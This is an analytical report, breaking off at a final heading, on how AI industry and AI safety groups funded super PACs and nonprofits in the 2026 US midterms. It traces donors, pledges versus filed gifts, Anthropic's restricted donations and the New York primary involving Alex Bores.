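The fund did not shrink when the threat eased. Donald Trump, who had courted the crypto industry, won the 2024 election, and the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025. Yet Fairshake and other crypto committees had roughly $260 million for 2026, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Some of this was probably left over from 2024. But the industry still had reasons to stay in politics, because a later administration could reverse the SEC's decisions and lawmakers Fairshake had helped would face reelection.

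White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) reported that crypto committees spent $170.5 million on the 2026 elections, up from $130 million in 2024. About $125.5 million of this helped Republicans and $45 million helped Democrats. Most of the money supported candidates, but PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (2026) put spending against candidates at $54.4 million, nearly a third of the total it counted.

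The industry lost the race it spent the most on. Brown ran for the Senate again in Ohio and won, despite $40 million of crypto spending for his opponent. The committees should have had up to $90 million left afterwards, but the true figure may be much lower because PaidForPolitics also found $70 million in gifts from them to other political groups. It is too early to know whether the defeat will make donors less willing to refill the fund.

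### One fortune against several companies

Protect Our Future depended on one donor, and no one else was ready to replace him. Fairshake could have lost any one of its main donors and still been among the largest super PACs. Without Coinbase's contribution in May 2024, for example, Fairshake would have received $60 million that month instead of $85 million.

Having several donors protects a fund against one company's fraud or bankruptcy, but less well against an industry-wide crash. Coinbase earns more when people trade more crypto, which they tend to do when prices are rising, and Ripple holds large amounts of its own token. Andreessen Horowitz was less exposed, because its crypto business, with $7.6 billion of assets, was only one part of the firm. A long slump would probably have hurt all three, even if none went bankrupt.

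The donors also had different reasons to give. Bankman-Fried had business interests in Washington, but he presented Protect Our Future as a way to prevent pandemics, a cause that earned him no money. Fairshake's donors expected political success to protect their companies' profits. If those profits fell, they would have less to give, but if hostile regulation caused the fall, they would have a stronger reason to give a larger share of what remained.

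Neither fund shows what happens when many people become rich at once and give to a cause that may cost them money. Anthropic's staff are closer to that position. Their wealth is legitimate but, like Bankman-Fried's, depends heavily on one company.

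## August 2025 to March 2026: AI investors and executives fund Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the industry side's main fund, took its design, one of its largest donors and one of its strategists from Fairshake. It registered as a super PAC on 15 August 2025. Ten days later it launched publicly with a claimed $100 million, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported.

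Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a reprint of the launch press release, sets out the group's aims. It would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as well as the politicians who backed them. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and go national in 2026.

### One lead committee and its affiliates

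Two consultants from opposite parties run the network. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto, who is also a spokesman for Fairshake, worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo.

The lead committee collects most of the money and passes some of it to two other super PACs, Think Big, which spends on Democratic contests, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It gave each of them $5 million on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million on 24 February 2026. In March, it also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee.

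The fourth part of the network is the nonprofit Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its job as advertising the industry's legislative programme rather than backing candidates. In November 2025 the nonprofit began a $10 million campaign for a national AI law that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

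Leading the Future, the lead super PAC, paid for very little of that campaign. NOTUS reported that the super PAC gave the nonprofit $5 million, but its filing for 2025 lists a single donation to the nonprofit, of $500,000 on 9 October. If the campaign cost as much as announced, at least $9.5 million must have come from donors whose names are not public.

### Six sources of money

The super PACs' filings through March 2026 show very few outside gifts. The table combines the lead committee's two filings with gifts to its affiliates, as listed by NOTUS and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

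| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25m |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5m |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5m |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | Think Big | $500,000 |
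| By 31 December 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises, a company of the investor Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25m |

The gifts total $75.85 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave 66% of this, the Brockmans (a married couple) gave 33%, and all other donors together gave about 1%. The lead committee also earned $436,000 in bank interest, which is more than it received from Perplexity.

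Citation Needed gives a higher total of $80.8 million, but it appears to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to the lead committee and again when the committee transferred it to Think Big. Without the transfer, the two totals agree.

The press release said other prominent firms and individuals would join "in the coming weeks". Seven months later, the federal filings still listed only the backers named at the launch. Others may have given to Build American AI, the part of the network that does not have to name its donors.

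### How much of the announced money was pledges

The network announced a larger total three times, and each time the total was well above what its super PACs had received from outside donors.

| Announcement | Announced total | Outside gifts in filings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over $100m | $25.1m | about $75m |
| January 2026 | over $125m | $50.9m | about $74m |
| April 2026 | over $140m | $75.9m | about $64m |

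In August the network described the $100 million as "committed", which can include money not yet paid. Only a quarter of it had reached the lead super PAC by the launch, and all but $100,000 of that came from Andreessen Horowitz.

The January figure is harder to explain, because the network said it had raised the $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left at the end of the year. If all the money had arrived in cash, the network must have spent $55 million by then. But according to the filings, its super PACs had spent only about $1 million outside the network. Build American AI, which was about three months old, would have had to spend nearly all of the other $54 million, more than five times the announced cost of its campaign. It is much more likely that most of the $55 million had not arrived.

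Two promised gifts would account for nearly all of it. The Brockmans had pledged another $25 million for 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a website that summarised reporting by WIRED. Andreessen Horowitz paid its second $25 million in February. The January total probably included that gift too, because the announced total rose by only about $15 million between January and April, less than the gift itself.

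The January figure therefore divides roughly into $51 million in gifts to super PACs, $50 million in pledges, and $24 million for Build American AI and any other groups that do not file with the FEC. The cash figures fit this estimate, since the network announced about $20 million more in the bank than its super PACs reported. The nonprofit would account for that difference if it had received about $24 million and spent a few million by the end of December.

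By April, the super PACs had received about $76 million of the announced $140 million. Another $25 million was probably the Brockmans' unpaid pledge, leaving about $39 million for the nonprofit, state committees and any other pledges. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Greg Brockman later told staff he had no plans to make the second gift, so perhaps a sixth of the $140 million never arrived.

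### What the donors' fortunes are made of

The Andreessen Horowitz gifts came from A16Z Capital Management, the company that runs the firm's investment funds. The filings attribute half of each gift to each founder, as with the firm's gift to Fairshake, because federal rules treat a gift from a partnership as also coming from its partners.

Venture capital firms earn most of their income from an annual fee, often about 2% of the money they manage, and a share of the profits when their funds sell investments. It isn't clear which of these paid for the political gifts, but the fees alone could have covered them. Andreessen Horowitz managed about $46 billion in 2025. A 2% fee on that would be about $920 million a year, and the two gifts together would be a little over 5% of it. The gifts' actual share of fees is probably higher, since older funds tend to pay lower fees.

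When AI companies do well, investors put more money into venture funds. The firms that manage these funds collect fees long before the funds sell any shares, and they can use that income for political gifts. In January 2026, a month before its second gift, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it had raised another $15 billion.

Andreessen and Horowitz also had money from earlier companies. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s, and he and Horowitz sold their software company Opsware to Hewlett-Packard for $1.6 billion in 2007. Forbes put Andreessen's wealth at about $1.9 billion in 2025. The $25 million in his name was 1.3% of that, though Forbes may have undervalued his stakes in private funds, in which case the percentage is lower. Horowitz's share would be similar if his fortune is about as large.

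The Brockmans' fortune depends much more on AI. In May 2026 Greg Brockman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that his stake in the company was worth close to $30 billion. The couple's $25 million gift to Leading the Future was about 0.08% of that, or a little over 0.1% of the stake's value at the time of the gift, when OpenAI's valuation was lower. In the same month they also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump, so the two gifts together were twice those percentages.

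Andreessen gave about 16 times as large a share of his wealth as the Brockmans did. If they had given the same share as he did, they would have contributed nearly $400 million, about five times what the network's super PACs had received from all donors.

Part of the difference may come from the share of wealth that was liquid. OpenAI was a private company, so Brockman could not sell shares whenever he liked. He may not have needed to, because he could have had money from his earlier job as chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company. There is no public record of which assets paid for the gift.

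Brockman had clearly become more willing to give, though. According to Attack of the Fanboy, his largest earlier political donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. That was the most one donor could legally give a candidate across the primary and general elections, which explains some of the difference, but he could have given more to a super PAC that year. Brockman has said that he gives to shape AI policy, not out of loyalty to a party.

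The smaller donors could easily afford their gifts. Conway's wealth comes from early investments in companies such as Google and PayPal. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company whose share price rose sharply during the AI boom, although it does not build frontier models. Even if each man's fortune were $1 billion, Conway's gift would be 0.05% of it and Lonsdale's 0.025%. Perplexity gave $100,000 of company cash, about 0.0005% of its reported valuation of $20 billion.

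### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta runs its own political operation. Its political engagement page lists four organisations through which it supports state candidates who agree with its policies. They are Section 527 organisations, a tax category for groups whose main purpose is to influence elections. The federal totals for Leading the Future and its rivals do not include these organisations because they work on state elections.

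The best-known of the four, the American Technology Excellence Project, received $45 million to fight state AI bills. Forge the Future supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats. The fourth works only in California.

Meta's total commitment to the four committees is uncertain, but it is more likely to be $65 million than $130 million. The lower figure equals the $45 million plus the $20 million that an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists for the California committee. Axios instead described the $65 million as new money for the Republican and Democratic committees, on top of the $45 million, which would make the total $130 million with California included. The tracker lists only $1.9 million in spending and describes the two largest committees as dormant, but its figures need checking against state records.

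Either sum is small for Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, nearly all from advertising. At that rate, the company took in $65 million in less than three hours. A committee of independent directors oversees Meta's policy on political contributions, and the spending goes through the same internal approvals as any other expense. The amount isn't limited by any single person's fortune, but it depends on whether executives think state laws threaten Meta's AI plans, on which the company says it is spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

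A third industry-side fund, Innovation Council Action, appeared at the end of March 2026. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, announced its $100 million campaign for the president's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). The group is a 501(c)(4) and has not named its donors. Axios reported that it planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI policies and use the scores to decide whom to help.

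The new group, Innovation Council Action, was a response to the White House's reported displeasure that donors who also supported Trump were funding Leading the Future, a network that helped Democrats. But almost three months after its announcement, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group, no donations to federal super PACs and no advertising on Meta or Google. Its promotional YouTube video had 15 views. A spokesperson insisted that earlier reports about the group's spending and structure were accurate.

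| Industry-side fund | Announced by April 2026 | Visible in federal filings | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | over $140m | $75.9m | Venture capital firm, Brockmans, a few smaller donors |
| Meta's four organisations | $65m, or possibly $130m | Not covered | Company revenue |
| Innovation Council Action | $100m | None found by June 2026 | Undisclosed |

The announcements add up to at least $305 million for the industry side, four times what outside donors had given to super PACs according to federal filings. The $100 million from Innovation Council Action should count for little in any comparison with the safety side until there is some sign that the group has the money.

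### New wealth or the threat of state laws

Shortly before these funds appeared, Congress refused to protect the AI industry from state regulation, and AI companies became far more valuable. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later.

In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the idea. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Andreessen Horowitz made its first payment to Leading the Future just over seven weeks later.

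The funds' next actions also suggest that state laws were the cause. Leading the Future started its work in particular states, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law. Build American AI launched its campaign in November, while supporters of the moratorium were making another attempt in Congress, which also failed. Meta set up its committees specifically for state politics. By April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) had linked the industry's record spending to a growing patchwork of state rules.

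New wealth was probably not the main cause, since Andreessen Horowitz's gifts did not grow with it. The firm gave $25 million to Fairshake in May 2024, then the same amount to Leading the Future in August 2025 and again in February 2026. It could already afford gifts of this size before most of the rise in AI valuations, and Meta could have afforded its committees many years earlier. The AI boom also enriched thousands of people who do not appear in the filings.

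New wealth is a better explanation for the Brockmans. It probably made a $25 million gift affordable for them, when a few years earlier they would have noticed the loss. But it doesn't explain why they gave it in September 2025, when OpenAI had already been worth more than $100 billion for nearly a year.

The threat of state laws can't be the whole explanation either. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both opposed it, but no one started a national AI super PAC. The governor vetoed the bill that September, which removed the immediate threat. About five weeks later, Fairshake's preferred candidates did well in the 2024 elections. That gave AI donors a method to copy, and by the summer of 2025 they also had a new defeat to reverse.

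Political donors in general were also giving unusually early. MAGA Inc. raised about $200 million in the eight months after the 2024 election, more than six times the previous record for such a period, according to the Brennan Center (2025). Almost all of it came in gifts of $1 million or more. Rich donors in several industries were trying to win influence with a new administration, so some of the AI money might have arrived in 2025 even without the Senate vote.

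On balance, the defeat of the moratorium explains the timing of the industry's donations better than rising valuations do. The political share changed more in 2025 than any other term in the formula for political money. The industry side's funds may therefore grow quickly when Congress or a large state threatens to regulate AI, even if share prices are flat. They may also shrink during a boom if donors get the federal law they want or decide that elections are a poor way to get it.

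## November 2025 to July 2026: Anthropic and its staff fund the safety side

Leading the Future had no organised opponent for its first three months. In November 2025 two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who want safety rules for AI. Anthropic became the nonprofit's largest known donor, and Anthropic's staff became the largest group of named donors to the nonprofit's super PACs. But most of the money the group had announced by the summer of 2026 came from people whose names are not public, so it is hard to tell how much depends on AI share prices.

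### A nonprofit and three super PACs

Public First Action works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports candidates from both parties. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

Leading the Future's known donors gave directly to its super PACs, while most safety-side money goes first to the nonprofit, which then pays the super PACs. The table combines Citation Needed's list of gifts with the second-quarter filings that Axios summarised. It leaves out transfers between the super PACs.

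| Source of the super PACs' money, to 30 June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public First Action, up to the end of March | $5.6m |
| Public First Action, April to June | about $13m |
| Anthropic staff | $3.4m |
| Other named donors | $1.0m |
| Total | about $23m |

Citation Needed's total is only $12.9 million because it omits nearly $10 million that Jobs and Democracy received from the nonprofit in the second quarter. The higher figure, which includes that money, fits what the committees had spent and still held. Leading the Future's lead super PAC had received $75.8 million by the same date (Fearn, 2026), about 3.3 times as much as the safety committees.

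### From $50 million to $80 million

In February 2026 Carson said the group had raised nearly $50 million. This probably included $20 million Anthropic announced that month, but it is unclear which organisations Carson was counting. When reporters asked whether the money had gone to the nonprofit or the super PACs, a spokesperson did not answer, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

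On 30 June Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic had not given again by then. If the February figure included Anthropic's gift, other donors' contributions doubled from about $30 million to about $60 million in a little over four months, and two-thirds of the increase came in those ten days.

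The organisers said the surge was a backlash against the industry's spending to attack candidates who favour regulation. The dates support this, because the ten days included the New York primary of 23 June, which Alex Bores lost after Leading the Future had spent millions against him. The size of the surge also suggests that the money came from a few rich people, since it would take 200 gifts of $100,000 to reach $20 million.

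Outsiders can confirm only about half of the $80 million. Anthropic has confirmed its $20 million, named donors gave the super PACs about $4 million, and the nonprofit passed on more than $18 million of other people's money. Together these come to about $43 million, or 54% of the total. Leading the Future's super PACs had also received about 54% of the $140 million that their network announced in April, so neither side's announced total is clearly more trustworthy.

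### Anthropic's two gifts

Many people at first assumed that Anthropic's $20 million was campaign money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported it that way on the day of the announcement, and several other outlets assumed the same. In April, an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred using the money to influence federal elections.

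Anthropic revealed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The ban may explain the restriction, although the company described the gift simply as support for public education and responsible AI.

The misunderstanding probably helped the safety side. As Transformer pointed out, the group looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future because a rapidly growing AI company seemed to be behind its campaigns. This may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians that they could support regulation without being outspent. Fairshake had shown that a large fund can influence politicians before it spends anything. A quarter of the safety group's apparent fund could not legally go to the campaigns that politicians had in mind.

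Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July. This time it stated the restriction openly and more broadly, saying that neither gift could be used to influence an election for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026).

In its July announcement, Anthropic cited AI progress as a reason to give more. It pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, its model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and said transparency rules were no longer enough. It wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine them, and block models that could cause a catastrophe. AI progress may therefore have made Anthropic more willing to give, as well as more able. But the company may also have had other motives, since the gift came four weeks after Bores lost.

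Anthropic could easily afford both gifts. Investors valued the company at nearly $1 trillion by September, and the two gifts together equal about 0.004% of that. Like Coinbase's gifts to Fairshake, they came from company funds.

Even with the restriction, the gifts can allow more election spending, because lawyers usually put the limit on a 501(c)(4) group's election work at half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend up to almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections. Without that education spending, the group would need other non-election spending to balance its transfers to super PACs. Transformer warned that the safe limit may be well below half, which would make the effect smaller.

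The group also buys issue advertisements. In one campaign, it told viewers that New Jersey needed leaders like Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Tax law does not necessarily treat such an advertisement as election work, but it is not known whether Anthropic's money paid for this campaign.

### Six large donors and many small ones

Anthropic's staff, separately from the company, had given $5.29 million to AI-related political groups and candidates by October 2026, according to the *Anthropic* page of Transformer's campaign finance tracker.

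| Recipients | Number of gifts | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PACs | 15 | $4.15m | 78% |
| Candidates' campaigns | 255 | $0.78m | 15% |
| AnthroPAC | 384 | $0.36m | 7% |

Six people gave nearly all of the super PAC money:

| Donor | Gifts to super PACs |
|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren, technical staff | $1.005m |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | $1m |
| Daniel Ziegler, machine learning researcher | $790,000 |
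| Jan Leike, safety researcher | $600,000 |
| Shauna Kravec, technical staff | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph, technical staff | $250,000 |

Ziegler gave to Dream NYC, an independent super PAC that supported Bores. The others gave to the Public First committees, mostly in the weeks before the New York primary. Four of them together gave the Public First super PAC $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June. That super PAC transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy during the quarter, and Jobs and Democracy spent heavily on Bores. These donors seem to have given for one urgent contest rather than to build a reserve.

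Gifts to candidates are much smaller because the law limits them. A person may give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 political donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. Among employees who gave directly to campaigns, the median total was $6,500. The tracker's later figure for campaigns is lower, probably because it covers only candidates with a connection to AI policy.

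Matching Amodei's $1 million would take 143 people each giving Bores the $7,000 maximum. But a dollar given to a campaign may be worth more than one given to a super PAC. The candidate can use it to hire staff or organise volunteers, while a super PAC must pay its own staff and plan its advertising without the campaign's help.

AnthroPAC, which registered on 3 April 2026, gives Anthropic employees another way to fund candidates. The company set it up, but the money comes from voluntary staff contributions of at most $5,000 per person per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Unlike a super PAC, it can give money directly to candidates. About 50 people had given the maximum by October, and their contributions make up roughly 70% of its $360,000.

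Contribution limits weaken the link between share prices and employees' giving. An employee who has already given a candidate $7,000 can't give that candidate more in the same election cycle, however much Anthropic's shares rise. Giving to campaigns and AnthroPAC can still grow if more employees take part or if donors support more candidates. Donations to super PACs aren't limited, so a sudden increase in staff wealth would affect them most.

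### What staff could afford

A typical donor at Anthropic did not need to sell shares, because employees of AI companies often earn high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and a few earn millions. The median of $6,500 is 1% of a $650,000 salary. Gifts of $250,000 to $1 million are more likely to have come from share sales, although the filings do not show what a donor sold.

While Anthropic was a private company, staff could sell only the shares its tender offers allowed. If those sales raised $1 billion, the staff's $5.29 million in political gifts came to about 0.5% of the proceeds, and if they raised $5 billion, about 0.1%. In either case, staff could have given far more without selling another share, but many had pledged much of their wealth to charity.

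The founders gave an even smaller share of their wealth. If Amodei owned just 1% of Anthropic, the stake would have been worth nearly $10 billion in September, and the $1 million gift would be about 0.01% of that. The Brockmans gave Leading the Future about 0.08% of the value of Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI. The tracker lists $5,000 each from two other Anthropic founders, Jack Clark and Samuel McCandlish, and about $2,000 from Jared Kaplan.

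The total of $5.29 million leaves out some political gifts. Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown, another founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Brown had not previously given to Republicans, and Shultz linked the change to Anthropic's attempts to improve its relations with the Trump administration. The gift may have helped the company's political position, but it is not clearly money for AI safety. Beale (2026) reported in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that employees also gave more than $64,000 to state candidates and committees in Massachusetts while legislators there were considering AI safety rules. Any gifts employees made to Public First Action itself would also be missing from the total, because the nonprofit does not name its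 donors.

### How much of the money comes from lab equity

The next table breaks down the $80 million that Public First Action announced in June, assuming that the total included gifts made directly to the super PACs. If the total excluded those gifts, the unnamed donors gave about $60 million.

| Source | Amount | Share | Does it come from lab equity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first gift | $20m | 25% | No, company funds |
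| Anthropic staff, named | $3.4m | 4% | Probably most of it |
| Other named donors | $1.0m | 1% | Perhaps a little |
| Unnamed donors | about $56m | 70% | Unknown |

Lab equity could therefore account for anywhere from 4% to about three-quarters of the money. Anthropic's own $20 million depends on AI progress even though it does not come from share sales, because the company gets its cash from customers and investors.

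Carson said the unnamed donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). But Carson did not say how much these employees had given, and a thousand small gifts from them would matter less than one very large gift from someone outside the industry.

Employees with valuable shares have a tax reason to give to the nonprofit rather than to a super PAC. If they sell shares and give the proceeds to a super PAC, they usually owe tax on the gain, at a rate that can exceed a third for a rich Californian. They avoid that tax if they give the shares themselves to a 501(c)(4) group. Lab equity might therefore be more common among gifts from unnamed donors than among gifts from named ones. However, private companies often restrict transfers of their shares, so the tax advantage may have been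 hard to use before Anthropic's stock market listing.

People with no lab equity also give substantial sums. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to a Public First super PAC. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, gave to candidates in both parties. His ability to give depends more on crypto prices than on AI valuations.

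Both men said they were reacting to Leading the Future. Cohen wanted to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as possible. Eliosoff did not want AI to repeat 2024, when crypto money influenced what candidates were willing to say. Other donors told Curi they feared industry spending would silence candidates.

If many safety donors think this way, a large gift from an industry donor will alarm them and lead them to give more, so the two sides' funds can grow together even when AI valuations stay flat. Safety donors may also feel less urgency and give less if the industry stops spending. The named donors are too few to measure how strong this effect is.

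OpenAI employees also fund the safety side. Seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future and has support from tech workers, according to Fearn. One of the seven, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC. Mission Local found that OpenAI employees gave $86,000 to Bores and $93,000 to Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047. With another $5,000 to Public First, these gifts total about $600,000.

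The Brockmans gave Leading the Future about 40 times as much. So a rise in OpenAI's valuation makes donors on both sides richer, but in this period its shareholders gave far more political money to the industry side. A little of the safety side's money also comes from Google shares. Kate Woolverton, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, gave Public First $250,000.

Guardrails Alliance and its nonprofit had raised $11.7 million by October, according to Curi. Public First's accounts leave this money out, so they understate the safety side's total by a fairly small amount. Curi also reported that safety groups and individual donors had together spent $48 million on races by mid-October. That figure covers more than the independent expenditures in Public First's filings, so the two are not directly comparable.

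### The unnamed donors

Public First Action asks AI companies to be more open, so secrecy about its own donors is a particular problem. In April 2026 Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* estimated that the group had moved at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors into super PACs. None of this money could have come from Anthropic, because its gift could not be spent on elections. By the end of June the total had reached more than $18 million.

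At the time, Transformer found no other AI nonprofit doing this. Leading the Future had its own nonprofit, Build American AI, but did not rely mainly on it to pay for election campaigns. Voters could therefore find out who paid for most of the industry side's ads but not who paid for most of the safety side's.

Public First Action said its policy is not to comment on donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told Transformer that the group was representing the public's demand for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were "trying to buy". That explains why the group wants to raise money but not why its donors should stay anonymous. Cohen, who gave openly, defended the arrangement as "pretty standard". It is standard in American politics, and some employees of AI companies may have good reason to fear trouble at work if they fund a campaign against their employer's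 wishes. But seven OpenAI employees accepted that risk when they gave to Guardrails Alliance.

The secrecy makes it impossible to know how many people gave the missing $56 million or whether they can give as much again. If three or four people gave most of it, the fund could disappear as quickly as Bankman-Fried's did, but if it came from hundreds of lab employees, the fund should last longer and grow more when AI share prices rise. It is also unclear how much of the money came with restrictions like Anthropic's.

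### Which side Anthropic belongs on

Some observers count Anthropic's gifts as industry money rather than safety money. The Campaign Legal Center defines "Big AI" as a very small group of companies, executives and investors with a large financial interest in AI and in how governments regulate it. It includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz in the group, which it says has given more than $180 million to political organisations ahead of the 2026 election. Sledge likewise treated the two networks together as the AI industry's attempt to influence Congress.

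Citation Needed noted that critics also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would help its business. The best example is export controls on advanced chips, which Public First Action supports and which make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with Anthropic. Safety rules could also help a rich company if its rivals found them harder to follow.

Anthropic (2026) described its first gift as a counter to money on the other side. It said that "vast resources" had gone to groups that opposed safeguards, while few organisations supported safeguards. It denied that the policies it backs are for its own benefit, saying they would put companies like Anthropic under more scrutiny. It also said that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare most start-ups.

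The exemption for smaller developers is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to keep start-ups out of the market. It doesn't address the point about chips, where the company's commercial interest and its stated concern for safety lead to the same policy. But a company can benefit from one part of a programme and still support binding rules that would cost it money.

The Campaign Legal Center's method of sorting donors shows how much political money comes from people who profit from AI. If applied consistently, it would also put the OpenAI employees who fund Guardrails Alliance on the industry side, although they are paying to defeat the candidates their company's president supports. Sorting donors by what they want from government puts the employees and the president on opposite sides.

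The announced totals depend heavily on the choice. This table uses Leading the Future's $140 million for the industry side and, for the safety side, the $80 million announced in June plus Anthropic's July gift. It leaves out Meta's committees and Innovation Council Action.

| Treatment of Anthropic's $40m | Industry side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it on the safety side | $140m | $100m | 1.4 |
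| Leave it out | $140m | $60m | 2.3 |
| Count it on the industry side | $180m | $60m | 3.0 |

The industry figure probably includes the Brockmans' second $25 million, which they had not paid. Without it, the three ratios would be about 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6.

The middle row is the fairest guide to what each side could spend on campaigns, because Anthropic barred the use of its $40 million in elections. The dispute does not affect the ratio of 3.3 for super PAC receipts, which include none of Anthropic's corporate money. Also counting the gifts from Anthropic's staff as industry money would raise that ratio only to about 4.

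## June to November 2026: donations to Leading the Future stop while AI valuations rise

Filings for Leading the Future's super PACs show no sizeable outside gift between mid-February and the end of September 2026. Safety donors gave more in the months around the two networks' biggest fight of the year, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June. Investors were paying rising prices for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic during those months, so donors on both sides should have given more if political money follows AI valuations.

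### What each side spent on Alex Bores

Published figures for the New York race differ. Sledge put the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. Stan reported more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, a total of at least $23 million. Citation Needed lists $8.2 million against him and $13.2 million for him, a total of $21.4 million, which is close to Sledge's figure. Stan's $15 million may include spending on other candidates, since Public First's committees had spent $15.6 million on all the Democrats they supported.

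Using the lower figure, the safety side still outspent the industry side by 1.6 to 1, although its super PACs had received less than a third as much money. It did so by concentrating its spending on Bores, who accounted for more than half of what Public First's super PACs had spent by late October, compared with 22% of Leading the Future's final total.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but the industry gained little from his defeat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the state AI safety law that made Bores a target, and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supports AI regulation and has an interest in portraying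 the attacks as a failure, but Leading the Future did not celebrate the result either. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

Safety donors responded to the race by giving more. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and Anthropic made its second restricted gift in July. New groups joined in the autumn. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Guardrails Alliance had announced $1.65 million in new donations and that another safety super PAC, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. Public First also gave $3 million more to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress.

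However, Public First's own advertising slowed. Its independent expenditures rose only from $20.8 million in early July to $23.3 million in late October. Many of its donors had said they were giving to counter Leading the Future, which was also spending little in those months.

### Seven months without a large donation

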